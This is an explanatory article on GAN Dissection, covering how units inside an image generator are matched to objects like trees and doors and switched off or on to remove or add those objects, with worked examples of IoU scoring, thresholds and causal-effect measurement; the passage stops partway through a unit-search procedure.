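# Adding and removing objects in generated images by switching network units on and off

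## What is inside an image generator that could be switched on or off?

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures resembling a collection of photographs. It computes each picture in many steps, and anyone with a copy of the network can read or overwrite the intermediate results while it runs. Some of these results correspond to objects. For example, one group of values is high wherever the finished picture will have a tree, and another wherever it will have a door. Setting such a group to zero can erase the object from the picture, and setting it to high values can add one. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) developed this kind of editing in *GAN Dissection* for generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Researchers have since applied the idea to diffusion models, a newer type.

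### Two networks in training, one afterwards

During training, a GAN consists of two networks. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers, the *latent vector* z, into an image G(z). The *discriminator* takes an image and returns a single number indicating whether it is a real photograph or the generator's work. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) likens the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. In the standard version, the discriminator's output runs from 0 for fake to 1 for real. Training adjusts the discriminator to push its output for a generated image, D(G(z)), towards 0, and adjusts the generator to push it towards 1.

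The adjustment works because both networks are differentiable, so one can calculate whether slightly increasing each of the generator's weights would raise or lower the discriminator's output. The calculation runs backwards from that output through the discriminator and into the generator. The photographs affect the generator only through this calculation, since the generator never receives a photograph as input. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes the discriminator as a loss function (a measure of error) that adapts during training. The discriminator is discarded when training ends.

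Bau's group analyzed the Progressive GAN, designed by Karras and colleagues. Its discriminator gives a score with no fixed upper or lower limit, but otherwise competes with the generator in the same way. The name comes from the training schedule. Karras and colleagues began with networks that handled images of only 4×4 pixels, then added layers for 8×8, 16×16 and so on, fading each new block in gradually while the older layers kept training. The networks could therefore learn the large-scale structure of the pictures first and the fine detail later. Training became more stable, and often two to six times faster for results of similar quality.

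### From 512 numbers to a picture

The generators in the main studies make images of 256×256 pixels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes their layout. The latent vector holds 512 numbers drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The first layer mixes all 512 into every position of a 4×4 grid, so none of them corresponds to a particular spot in the picture.

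From there the network alternates between convolution, which computes new values from the old ones, and upsampling, which doubles the width and height of the grid by copying each value into a 2×2 block. It applies two convolutions at 4×4, upsamples to 8×8, applies two more convolutions, and repeats this pattern until the grid has as many positions as the image has pixels. A fifteenth layer converts the values at each position into amounts of red, green and blue.

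| Layers | Grid | Units per layer | Pixels of the final image under one grid position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (the colours) | 1 |

(The 2018 paper counts 14 internal layers, because it leaves out the one that makes the colours.)

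Most of the edits happen at layer4, the second of the two layers on the 8×8 grid. For each image, this layer outputs a stack of 512 grids, each of which is one channel, or *unit*. A unit's *activation* is its value at one grid position for one image. Its *feature map* is its whole 8×8 grid of values, though many authors also use that term for all 512 grids together.

A single set of weights computes all 64 values of a unit. To find the activation at one position, the network takes the previous step's values for all 512 channels in the 3×3 neighbourhood around that position. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a function (a leaky ReLU) that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. A unit in layer4 therefore has 3×3×512 = 4,608 weights, which are the same at every position. A pattern that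 raises the unit's activation near the left edge of the grid will do much the same near the right edge. It therefore makes sense to ask what the unit as a whole corresponds to, rather than asking about each position separately.

On the project page for *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) use the word "neuron" for an entire channel, which has a value at every position of the grid, so the term can mislead. They report that in a generator of church scenes, unit 365 of layer4 draws trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass and unit 276 towers. Adding or removing an object usually takes more than one unit. Each button in the group's painting demo stands for a set of 20 units, and the edits in the papers also typically switch about 20 at a time, or about 4 per cent of the layer.

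An edit can cover the whole grid or only a few positions. Each position in layer4 corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels in the finished image, but it also affects pixels outside that patch, because every later 3×3 convolution mixes neighbouring positions. Over layers 5 to 14, this spread adds up to as much as 62 pixels on each side of the patch. Switching units at a single position can therefore produce an object much bigger than the patch, and can also disturb things nearby.

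The later layers receive only the output of layer4, with no direct access to the latent vector z. Bau's group write this as two steps, r = h(z) and x = f(r), where r is the full set of values at the chosen layer, h is the part of the network before it, f is the part after it and x is the image. At layer4, r consists of 512 × 64 = 32,768 numbers. If some of these numbers are changed and f is run again, any difference in the image comes from that change alone.

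### What the generator learned from, and who counts the trees

The photographs come from *LSUN*, a collection that Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) assembled at Princeton. They searched Google Images for each category's name combined with hundreds of adjectives, such as "messy" and "desolate", which gave them close to a hundred million image addresses per category. Paid workers then answered yes-or-no questions about small samples, such as whether an image showed a kitchen. A classifier trained on their answers sorted the clear cases, and the doubtful ones went into another round. In a check of eleven object categories, about nine in ten labels were right. The collection covers ten kinds of scene, including outdoor churches, kitchens, bedrooms and conference rooms, and twenty kinds of object.

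Each LSUN label applies to a whole photograph, and the generator never receives it. Karras and colleagues trained a separate network for each category, so the label "church" was used only to select the training photographs. Human judgement shaped that selection, but nothing in the training set marks where a tree stops and a wall begins, or that trees and walls are different things. If the finished generator has units that correspond to trees, they came from regularities in the pictures.

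Sources disagree on the number of outdoor church photographs in the dataset. The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues gives 1.26 million, while the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 126,227 for training, compared with 3,033,042 bedroom photographs. The larger church figure looks like the result of a misplaced decimal point. The discrepancy makes little difference to the experiments, since Karras and colleagues used 100,000 images for every category except bedrooms and dogs, for which they used all available images.

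The names for objects come from a separate network that plays no part in making the images. This *segmentation network* labels each pixel of a finished image with what it shows, such as tree, building or sky. The one used in these studies was trained on ADE20K, a separate dataset of labelled scenes, and the 2018 version of the method could use it to find 336 classes of object, plus some parts and materials. The network makes it routine to measure an edit by generating thousands of images, counting the tree pixels, altering the units, regenerating the images from the same latent vectors and counting again.

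The segmentation network makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report an average score of 23.4% on objects, calculated as the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. That is low, but the average covers hundreds of classes, and the network probably does better on trees and buildings than on rare classes. It may also mislabel parts of unrealistic images that look unlike the photographs it was trained on. When Bau and colleagues applied their method to a weaker GAN trained on bedrooms, the labels for its units included sky, ground and building. Progressive GAN images look much more like real photographs, so the risk is smaller there. Still, "tree pixels" in this literature always means the pixels that this network labels as tree.

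### Variables for objects, or only patterns of pixels?

The idea of removing an object by silencing channels predates the Progressive GAN. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried it on a generator of 64×64-pixel bedroom pictures. They drew 52 boxes by hand around the windows in 150 generated samples. Then they fitted a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to predict, from the activations at a position in one of the last layers, whether that position lay on a window. They counted every feature map with a positive weight as a window map, which gave them 200. When they dropped all 200 at every position and generated new bedrooms, the network "mostly forgets to draw windows", with other objects in their place.

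The demonstration was striking, but it was weak evidence. It covered one kind of object and a large number of channels. The authors judged the result by looking at examples and didn't measure how much of the windows had disappeared. They also didn't compare it with dropping 200 channels chosen at random.

In 2018 Bau and colleagues treated this as a general question about what a GAN contains. A well-trained generator puts doors on buildings but not on trees. It might do this with pixel patterns alone and have nothing inside that corresponds to a door, or it might have internal variables for the objects people recognise. If it has such variables, the next question is whether they produce the objects or only accompany them. On their project page, Bau and colleagues put the first question more bluntly, asking whether a GAN composes a scene from objects it knows or replays a memorised image.

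Layer4 must hold information about trees, because the later layers compute the entire picture from its 32,768 numbers. Nobody knew how that information was laid out. It might be spread thinly across all 512 units, in which case no small group would matter much to trees in particular, or it might be concentrated in a small group. In the concentrated case, as Bau and colleagues define it, the units can be split into two groups for a given class of object and set of positions, so that the object's appearance at those positions depends mainly on the first group and hardly at all on the second. An experiment can check whether the trained network has such a split for trees, doors or any other class.

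A unit whose feature map is active wherever trees appear may not help draw them. It could affect the sky between the branches, for example, or it could depend on the same earlier values as the units that draw the trees, and so rise and fall with them while having little effect on later layers. In a classifier, which takes in a finished image, a tree unit at least responds to trees. In a generator, as Bau and colleagues point out, the unit activates before the image exists, so it cannot be detecting anything. The way to learn what the unit does is to change its activation and look at the resulting image.

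From one latent vector of 512 numbers, the church generator makes an image of a stone building with trees in front of it. The generator can be run again on the same vector with 20 tree units in layer4 set to zero at all 64 positions. The layer's other 492 units are left alone, and the remaining layers finish the image. The new image shows the same building with fewer and smaller trees, or none. Over many images, a little more than half of the tree pixels disappear. Where leaves had covered part of the church, the new image shows walls and windows.

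## How are the units that go with trees or doors found?

To find the 20 tree units in that example, Bau and colleagues' 2020 study scored each of the 512 units in layer4 on how closely its active regions match the trees in the generated images, and took the 20 with the highest scores. They picked 20 door units in the same way. They call this scoring *dissection*. It doesn't change the network, so by itself it can only show that a unit is active where an object appears. In 2018, they had refined a similar ranking by measuring each unit's effect on the picture.

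Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for classifiers in *Network Dissection*, comparing units with photographs in which people had already labelled the objects pixel by pixel. A generator's pictures are new and have no such labels, so the segmentation network has to supply them.

### Scoring one unit against one class

For a tree unit in layer4, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate a sample of images and keep the unit's 8×8 feature map for each. The 2018 scores rest on 1,000 images.
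2. Enlarge each feature map to 256×256, so that every pixel has a value. Interpolation fills in the values between grid positions, which produces smooth blobs.
3. Set a threshold and mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds it. These pixels make up the unit's active region.
4. Run the segmentation network on the images and mark the pixels that it labels as tree.
5. Over the whole sample, count the pixels that lie in both regions and the pixels that lie in at least one. Divide the first count by the second.
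6. Do the same for every other class, and label the unit with the class that scores highest.

The number from step 5 is the *intersection over union*, or IoU. As Bau and colleagues wrote it in 2018, for a unit u and a class c:

IoU(u, c) = E_z |(r↑ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E_z |(r↑ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

Here r↑ is the unit's enlarged feature map, t is the threshold, and s_c(x) marks the pixels of image x that belong to class c. The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", the bars give the number of pixels, and E_z averages these counts over latent vectors. The averaging comes before the division, so an image without trees still lowers the IoU of a tree unit that is active in it. An IoU of 0 means the two regions never overlap, and 1 means they coincide exactly.

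The pixel counts in this example are invented. Suppose that, of the roughly 65.5 million pixels in a thousand images, the segmentation network labels 8 million as tree, and the unit is active on 5 million, of which 3 million are tree. The union is 8 + 5 − 3 = 10 million pixels, so the IoU for trees is 3/10 = 0.30. If buildings cover 20 million pixels and the unit is active on 1 million of them, the IoU for buildings is 1/(20 + 5 − 1), or about 0.04, so the unit gets the label "tree".

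An IoU of 0.30 may look low for a tree unit. The coarse grid is part of the reason, since a region enlarged from 8×8 values can't follow the outline of a tree. A unit that is active only on treetops also has a lower IoU because the rest of each tree falls outside the overlap.

### Where to put the threshold

The two main studies set the threshold by different rules, and this makes their scores hard to compare.

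In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class. For trees, they considered two yes-or-no facts about each pixel, whether the unit is active there and whether the pixel shows a tree. They chose the threshold that maximizes the *information quality ratio*, I/H. I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing one fact reduces the uncertainty about the other. H is the joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty in the two together. The ratio is 0 if the facts are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. The researchers set the thresholds on different images from those they used for the final scores.

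In 2020, Bau and colleagues used one threshold per unit, whatever the class: the level that the unit exceeds at 1 per cent of all pixels. (For the classifiers of 2017 the figure was 0.5 per cent.)

The table shows the invented tree unit at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Active pixels | Active pixels on trees | IoU | I/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (top 1%) | 0.66 million | 0.60 million | 0.07 | 0.04 |
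| Middle | 5 million | 3 million | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Low | 12 million | 4 million | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Of these three, the 2018 rule would choose the middle one. The 2020 rule always takes the first, where nine-tenths of the active region is tree but the IoU is only 0.07. The IoU is low because the active region covers 1 per cent of the pixels and trees cover 12 per cent, so even a unit whose active region was all tree would score just 0.08.

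Under the 1 per cent rule, the highest possible IoU depends on how much of the images an object fills. An object that covers about 1 per cent of the pixels could reach 1, while one that covers half of them could reach only 0.02. The 2020 study counts a match when the IoU exceeds 4 per cent, so a class that fills more than a quarter of the pixels can't match any unit. This limit doesn't affect the ranking of units for a single class, such as trees, because it is the same for all 512 units. But a unit with an IoU of 0.34 in the 2018 paper isn't necessarily a better match than one with 0.10 in the 2020 paper.

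The threshold can change a unit's label as well as its score. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, studied networks that take images as input and found that lowering the threshold favours some categories of label over others. They argue that a label based on the highest activations describes only a small part of what a unit does. They instead sort a unit's activations into several ranges and label each range separately. Setting a unit to zero removes its activations at every level, so switching off a unit with a good tree label might also remove something else from the picture. A label based on the top 1 per cent of activations can't rule that out.

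### Which units match which objects

Bau and colleagues found that unit 65 of layer3 in a dining room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and that unit 37 of layer4 in a living room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. The matched tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and how cluttered they are, so unit 65 doesn't match just one fixed pattern of pixels.

Many units can match one kind of object. In the same dining-room layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. In the living-room layer, 65 match sofas, so an edit that switches 20 of them leaves most unchanged. A generator can also draw an object without relying on a unit that has a high score for it. The kitchen generator in the 2020 study often draws large windows while its window unit, number 314, is inactive.

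In 2018, a unit counted as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy was above 0.75. Pixel accuracy normally means the share of pixels on which two maps agree, which makes the test very easy to pass for small objects. The invented tree unit would get 89 per cent at the middle threshold. A unit that was never active would get 88 per cent because most pixels aren't trees, so nearly all of the selection must come from the IoU.

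The units that match objects are mostly in the middle layers of the network. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer match an object, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects and their parts, with the greatest variety in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onwards, the units mostly match materials, edges and colours. In the kitchen generator, matches peak at layer 5, where Bau and colleagues report 19 object units, 41 part units, six colour units and one material unit.

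Unlike the generator, the classifier dissected for comparison has most of its object units in the last layers. This difference makes sense, since a classifier starts from pixels and ends with a decision about the whole scene, while a generator has to end with pixels, so its late layers produce surface detail.

The part classes in the 2020 study include both named parts, such as a person's head, and halves of objects. The researchers split each object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves, and treated each half as a class. With 335 object classes, these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 part classes. A part unit may therefore match the upper half of a window rather than a part with its own name.

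Which objects have matching units also depends on the training photographs. In the 2018 comparison of four scene types, the kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. The conference-room generator has units for seats, and separate units for people's heads and bodies.

Matches become more common as a generator improves. Bau and colleagues dissected a bedroom generator at several stages of training and found that both the number of matching units and their average IoU rose. They also compared versions of the Progressive GAN. Adding a measure of how varied a batch of images is to the discriminator increased the number of different objects, parts and materials with matching units by more than 40 per cent. The researchers take the rise during training as a sign that the generator gradually learns the structure of a bedroom. That is plausible, but better images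 are also easier for the segmentation network to label, which would raise the scores even if the organization of the units stayed the same.

Some matches could also be due to chance, because with hundreds of classes to choose from, even a meaningless unit will have a best match. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested for this by replacing the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier they had trained to recognize places, with 256 random mixtures of the same units. When they repeated the search, the number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80 per cent, so most of the original matches came from the units themselves and not from the size of the search. Because the test used a classifier, it supports the labels in generators only by analogy.

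### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for one layer of the living-room generator, layer4. For each of the 512 units, online workers looked at the images in which the unit was most active, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine answers, for a total of 3,728. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

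Dissection gave a label with an IoU above 0.05 to 154 of those 201 units. For 104 of them, the label matched the word people had used. Most of the other 50 labels were slightly more or less specific than the human ones, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, workers rated both sets of labels. Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 dissection labels and all 201 human labels.

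Agreement on 149 out of 154 units is impressive, but people had already found these units easy to name, so the result doesn't show whether any labels that dissection gave to the other 311 were accurate. Agreement was also lower in the earlier classifier study. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels from dissection and 91 per cent of the human ones. For the first layer, which responds to colours and textures, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent respectively.

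The five labels that raters rejected may not be mistakes. The workers had seen only the top 20 images for each unit, while dissection used 1,000. One of the five units was active mostly on sofas in its top 20 images, so people called it a sofa unit. Over all 1,000 it was active mostly on ceilings, and dissection labelled it "ceiling". The larger sample is probably a better guide to what will vanish when the unit is set to zero.

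Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain why top images are a lenient test. Raters who only check whether the top images contain the named thing learn how often it is present when the unit is very active, but not how often it is present when the unit is inactive. For example, if a unit is active for cats and dogs but no other animals, the label "animal" passes this check perfectly, because every cat and dog is an animal. In the paper's six-picture example, the IoU is 1 for "pet" but only 0.5 for "animal".

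The same paper tests 18 scoring measures on real units in two ways. One test deletes half of the correct concept labels at random, and the other adds about as many false labels as there are true ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. IoU fell for 94 per cent of units in the first test and for almost all of them in the second, and it was one of only five measures to pass. The top-image measure didn't fall for any unit in the second test.

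IoU is imperfect too, scoring 0.81 on units whose correct concept was known in advance, while a plain correlation between activations and labels scored 0.88 (1 is perfect). Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no threshold discards information, and that one threshold rarely suits every unit. They tested units from classifiers and language models, but the argument about top images applies to any network. By that argument, dissection's scoring method is better than the human check that was meant to validate it.

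### Missing words and wrong pixels

People consistently named 47 units that dissection did not label with confidence. Dissection failed on some of these because the segmentation network had no class for what they matched. For example, one unit is active on the white stripes that letterboxing leaves at the top and bottom of a picture.

One remedy is to drop the fixed list of words. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) had three people describe each of about 20,000 units in their own words, including 8,736 units from two versions of BigGAN, another GAN. They then trained a system to write such descriptions for new units. On four classifiers, its descriptions were closer to the human ones than dissection's labels were. It could produce phrases like "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in dissection's list, but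 it also made some strange mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Both the people and the system worked from the 15 images that activated each unit most, so their descriptions have the same top-image problem as the 2018 check. A free description also doesn't mark any pixels, so a segmentation network is still needed to count how many trees an edit has removed.

The segmentation network in these studies comes from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). This single network labels scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures. Its average IoU is 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. *Deep Grouping Model for Unified Perceptual Parsing* (2020) lists nearly the same figure for objects, with 77 per cent of pixels labelled correctly.

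These figures come from photographs. Distorted images produce false labels, such as "sky" in the weaker bedroom GAN, so Bau and colleagues check how realistic the images are when a given unit is highly active. They generate 200,000 images and compare the 10,000 in which the unit is most active with 50,000 photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. Ignoring the units with an FID of 55 or more removed the false labels from that bedroom generator, but other generators would need their own cut-offs.

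## What happens, step by step, when units are switched off or on?

Once each object has its list of units, an edit needs no further training and leaves the generator's weights alone. Suppose a user of the church generator wants a door in a blank wall:

1. The program runs the generator on a latent vector, shows the image and keeps r, the 32,768 values that layer4 produced along the way.
2. The user picks "door" and makes a short stroke on the wall. The program converts the stroke into positions on the 8×8 grid. With 32×32 pixels to each position, a dot 140 pixels from the left edge and 200 from the top falls in the fifth column and the seventh row.
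3. The word "door" selects 20 of the 512 units. The list is the same for every image and every place.
4. At the chosen positions, the program replaces the values of those 20 units with fixed high values. To erase a door, it would replace them with zeros.
5. The program runs layers 5 to 15 on the altered values and shows the new image.

Layers 1 to 4 don't run again, and the latent vector stays the same. Putting the old values back restores the original picture exactly.

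In 2018, Bau and colleagues ranked the units for each object and kept the top 20. The number was arbitrary, but they used the same one every time so that they could compare different objects and generators on equal terms.

### Zero for off, k for on

The 2018 paper writes U for the chosen units and P for the chosen positions. This splits r into two parts: r_U,P, which the edit overwrites, and r_rest, which it leaves alone. As before, f stands for the later layers:

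- Original image: x = f(r_U,P, r_rest)
- Ablation: x_a = f(0, r_rest)
- Insertion: x_i = f(k, r_rest)

P can be the whole grid or any part of it. To measure the effects, Bau and colleagues switched units off over the whole grid but switched them on at one position at a time. Each removal therefore set 1,280 values (20 units at 64 positions), while each insertion set only 20.

Zero is a natural choice for "off", though a unit can go lower. The leaky ReLU lets small negative numbers through, so an inactive unit is often slightly below zero, and ablation raises it a little. Where there are no trees, most tree units are probably near zero already, which would explain why the program can zero them at all 64 positions without much damage to the building.

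### How high is "on"?

The choice of k is less obvious. In 2018, Bau and colleagues set it to the unit's average activation at positions where the object is present, weighted by how fully the object covers each position. Suppose a door unit has a value of 6 at a position that a door fills completely, 4 at a position that a door half fills, and 1 at a position with no door. The weighted average is (1×6 + 0.5×4 + 0×1) / 1.5, or about 5.3. Each unit has its own average, so k is a list of numbers, one per unit, and the list is the same for every image and position.

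In 2020, Bau and colleagues used t_u, their 1 per cent threshold from dissection, as the "on" value, so a unit switched on is unusually active for that unit. A unit that matches both doors and windows would have the same t_u for both, whereas the 2018 rule would give it a separate average for each.

The 2018 average can also be quite low if a unit is very active on a few doors and inactive on most. Switching the unit "on" then sets it to a moderate value that it may seldom have. The threshold avoids this problem, although it might push a unit higher than a typical door requires. Both settings produced doors, but the two studies also chose their 20 units by different rules, so their results don't show which setting works better.

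### A strength control

A tool for painting needs something between "off" and "on". Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, combined ablation and insertion in one equation with an adjustable strength s. They built it for a tool that edits uploaded photographs, but the equation works on any set of layer4 values:

r_new = (1 − α) ⊙ r + α ⊙ (s·p)

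Here p holds the average activations for the object, much like k in 2018, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask α has one entry for each of the 32,768 values. An entry is 1 if the stroke covers that position and the unit belongs to the chosen object, and 0 otherwise. Where α is 1, s·p replaces the old value, and all other values stay the same.

For example, a unit might have a current value of 2 and an average of 5 for trees. With α = 1, a strength of 0 changes the value to 0, which is ablation. A strength of 1 changes it to 5, which is insertion with k = p, and a strength of 1.5 changes it to 7.5. The mask α can also be a fraction. With α = 0.5 and s = 1, the new value is 0.5×2 + 0.5×5 = 3.5. The 2018 search for the most effective units used the same kind of partial blend, with a separate fraction for each unit.

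The equation replaces a unit's value instead of adding to it, so a weak stroke meant to add foliage could thin out a tree. If the tree unit already has a value of 8 because a dense tree stands there, a "tree" stroke at strength 0.5 lowers it to 2.5.

### How far a small edit reaches

An edit at one position changes 20 of the layer's 32,768 values, or about 0.06 per cent. A stroke over six positions changes 120 values, and erasing trees from the whole picture changes 1,280, or 3.9 per cent.

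An edit can affect an area of the image much larger than the edited region. Each upsampling step doubles the width of the altered region, and each 3×3 convolution then widens it by one position on every side. The table shows how the altered region grows from a single edited position near the middle of the grid.

| After layer | Grid | Region the edit can affect | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
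| 4 | 8×8 | 1×1 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 16×16 | 6×6 | 14% |
| 8 | 32×32 | 16×16 | 25% |
| 10 | 64×64 | 36×36 | 32% |
| 12 | 128×128 | 76×76 | 35% |
| 14 | 256×256 | 156×156 | 37% |

Twenty numbers can thus affect more than a third of the pixels. Most of the widening happens in layers 5 to 8, where each grid position still covers many pixels. An edit in a corner of the grid can affect at most a square of 94×94 pixels, or 13 per cent of the image.

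These figures are upper limits, and the visible change is usually smaller. The architecture guarantees only that pixels outside the square stay unchanged.

The change can also grow as it passes through the network. In 2018, Bau and colleagues switched on door units at single positions and measured how much each later layer changed, relative to the usual size of its activations. On average, the change grew from layer to layer until it peaked at layer 12. How much it grew depended on what was already in that part of the scene.

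### The GANPaint demo

The group released a painting program called GANPaint with the 2018 paper. It displays generated churches and has a button for each kind of object. Gurnani and Wu's *Analysis of GANs* lists trees, grass, doors, skies, clouds, bricks and domes. The user picks an object and draws or erases it with a brush. Synced's *AI Brush* (2018) compared the interface to Microsoft Paint and reported that the tool had gone viral on social media.

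The project page describes GANPaint as one of the first tools for editing images with a GAN. An earlier program, iGAN, had to search for a latent vector whose image would match each drawing the user made. Bau and colleagues point out that GANPaint needs no search because the values to overwrite are already known.

Users can also combine edits, for example by adding a dome and then removing the grass. Each stroke overwrites its own entries in r, so the order of two strokes matters only where they change the same unit at the same position. There, the later change replaces the earlier one. Strokes in neighbouring places can still affect each other in the image. The version for photographs also has a brush-size control, three strengths (low, medium and high) and a list of past edits that users can delete individually.

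The project page still links to the demo, the code and three notebooks that run in a browser on Google's Colab service. The demo may not work, since it depends on a server that someone has to maintain. Its original address was on an IBM research server, according to the copy of the code's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *GANDissect*.

The code is more likely to be available. SrcLog's *gandissect* has statistics for the repository up to April 2026, which suggests that it was still online then, and lists it under the permissive MIT licence. The code may take some work to run, because the instructions date from an alpha release of November 2018 and require an Nvidia-compatible graphics processor and an old version of the PyTorch library. They explain how to start a local server with a simpler editing page, but list GANPaint itself as still to be done. The code for the 2020 paper is in a separate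 repository, along with the trained generators.

In a student project, Gurnani and Wu had dependency problems and limited computing power, so they built on the code for the demo and tutorials instead of the full package. They had to find new units to add windows and chairs. For each type of scene, they marked the object in 50 generated images, noted which units were most active in the marked areas, and kept the ten that came up most often.

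Switching these units on gave mixed results. Six of ten conference rooms gained a bright patch or a white panel resembling a window, but only two of ten churches gained a window. Three of ten dining rooms gained parts of chairs, such as legs or backs, and no restaurant gained a chair. Gurnani and Wu suggest that chairs vary too much in shape and contrast too little with their surroundings. Their way of choosing units may matter just as much. It counts how often a unit is active on a chair but, unlike IoU, doesn't penalize activity elsewhere. In the restaurants, one of their chair units was active over a wide area of each image. With ten test images per setting, the results are only a rough indication, but they suggest that overwriting values is easier than choosing the right units, and that a poor choice can ruin the edit.

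### What the user chooses and what the network fills in

The user chooses the object, the place and, in the version for photographs, the strength. The user can choose the place only coarsely, because the grid has just 64 positions. The basic edit does not specify a door's width, its colour or the direction it faces.

The later layers determine the door's size, material and style from the values that the edit leaves unchanged. At the edited position, 492 units still carry information about the original wall, as do all 512 units at each neighbouring position. Layer 5 combines this information with the 20 new values. In 2018, Bau and colleagues switched on the same door units at the same levels in five different buildings. The resulting doors differed in size, material and style, and each was aligned with its own wall. Switching on the units where a door already stood made that door larger.

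In the version for photographs, the user can also influence how an added object looks. The program can use activations from a reference picture instead of the general average p, so that a new tree looks somewhat like the tree in that picture.

In an example from the 2020 paper, a user painted a dome on a church that had a steeple. In the new image the dome replaced the steeple, although the user had not erased it. The program set 20 dome units to high values and left the other 492 unchanged, so they still carried values from the picture with a steeple. Layers 5 to 15 combined these two sets of values in a way that removed the steeple, and they also drew the join between the dome and the building below.

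## Do these units cause the object, or only accompany it?

A high IoU shows that a unit is active where trees appear, but its activity may only correlate with that of the units that produce the trees. For example, a unit that produces the shade under the branches might have a high IoU with trees, yet setting it to zero might only lighten the ground.

IoU also doesn't measure how the later half of the network uses a unit. It is calculated from the unit's activations and the finished picture, without the weights that layer 5 applies to the unit. If those weights were all close to zero, the unit could match trees perfectly and contribute almost nothing to them. Conversely, a unit that is active in many places besides trees has a low IoU but may have a large effect on leaves.

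Switching the units off can show whether they cause trees to appear or only accompany them, because any trees that vanish do so because of the edit. It is harder to infer from this how the generator produces trees when the units are left alone.

### Measuring the effect

In 2018, Bau and colleagues set a two-part standard. A set of units causes an object if the object appears when the units are on and disappears when they are off. They measured this with the *average causal effect*, or ACE, a standard quantity in causal statistics. For a set of units U and a class c:

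ACE(U, c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here x_i is the image with the units inserted, x_a is the image with them ablated, and s_c measures the amount of class c at the positions tested. E is the average over latent vectors and positions. To compare rare objects with common ones, the researchers divided the result by the average amount of the object in unedited images.

Suppose trees fill 12 per cent of the tested positions before any edit. The table shows two invented sets of units.

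| | Trees with units on | Trees with units off | Added by insertion | Removed by ablation | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 14% | 4% | 2 points | 8 points | 0.10 |
| Second set | 21% | 11% | 9 points | 1 point | 0.10 |

Both sets have an ACE of 0.10, or 0.83 after dividing by 0.12. But the first set is mainly useful for erasing trees and the second for painting them. The single figure hides this because it is the sum of two effects:

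ACE = (E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x)]) + (E[s_c(x)] − E[s_c(x_a)])

The first bracket measures whether the units can create the object, and the second measures whether the objects already in the picture depend on them. For a rare object, the first can be much larger than the second. Ablation can at most remove every door, so after the division it contributes no more than 1. If doors fill 1 per cent of positions and insertion raises that to 6 per cent, insertion contributes 5.

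Bau and colleagues also use "average causal effect" (ACE) for the effect of ablation or insertion alone. For objects in conference rooms, it is the share of the object's pixels that ablation removes, and for doors it is the effect of insertion. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), the record of a talk, uses the term in the same ways. Two ACE figures are therefore comparable only if they measure the same effect.

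### Searching for the most effective units

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. In 2018, Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight α, from 0 to 1, that sets how fully the edit applies to it. Partial insertion mixes the unit's current value with its "on" value k, and partial ablation mixes it with zero. If the current value is 4, k is 6 and α is 0.25, partial ablation changes the unit's value to 3 and partial insertion changes it to 4.5.

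Because the weights can change smoothly, the program can adjust all 512 together:

1. Start each weight at the unit's IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. The best match starts at 1, and a unit with half its IoU starts at 0.5.
2. Draw random latent vectors and pick single grid positions. In half of the cases, the object is present at the position. In the other half it is absent, but would appear if all 512 units were at k.
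3. Generate the partly ablated and partly inserted images, run the segmentation network on them and calculate the ACE.
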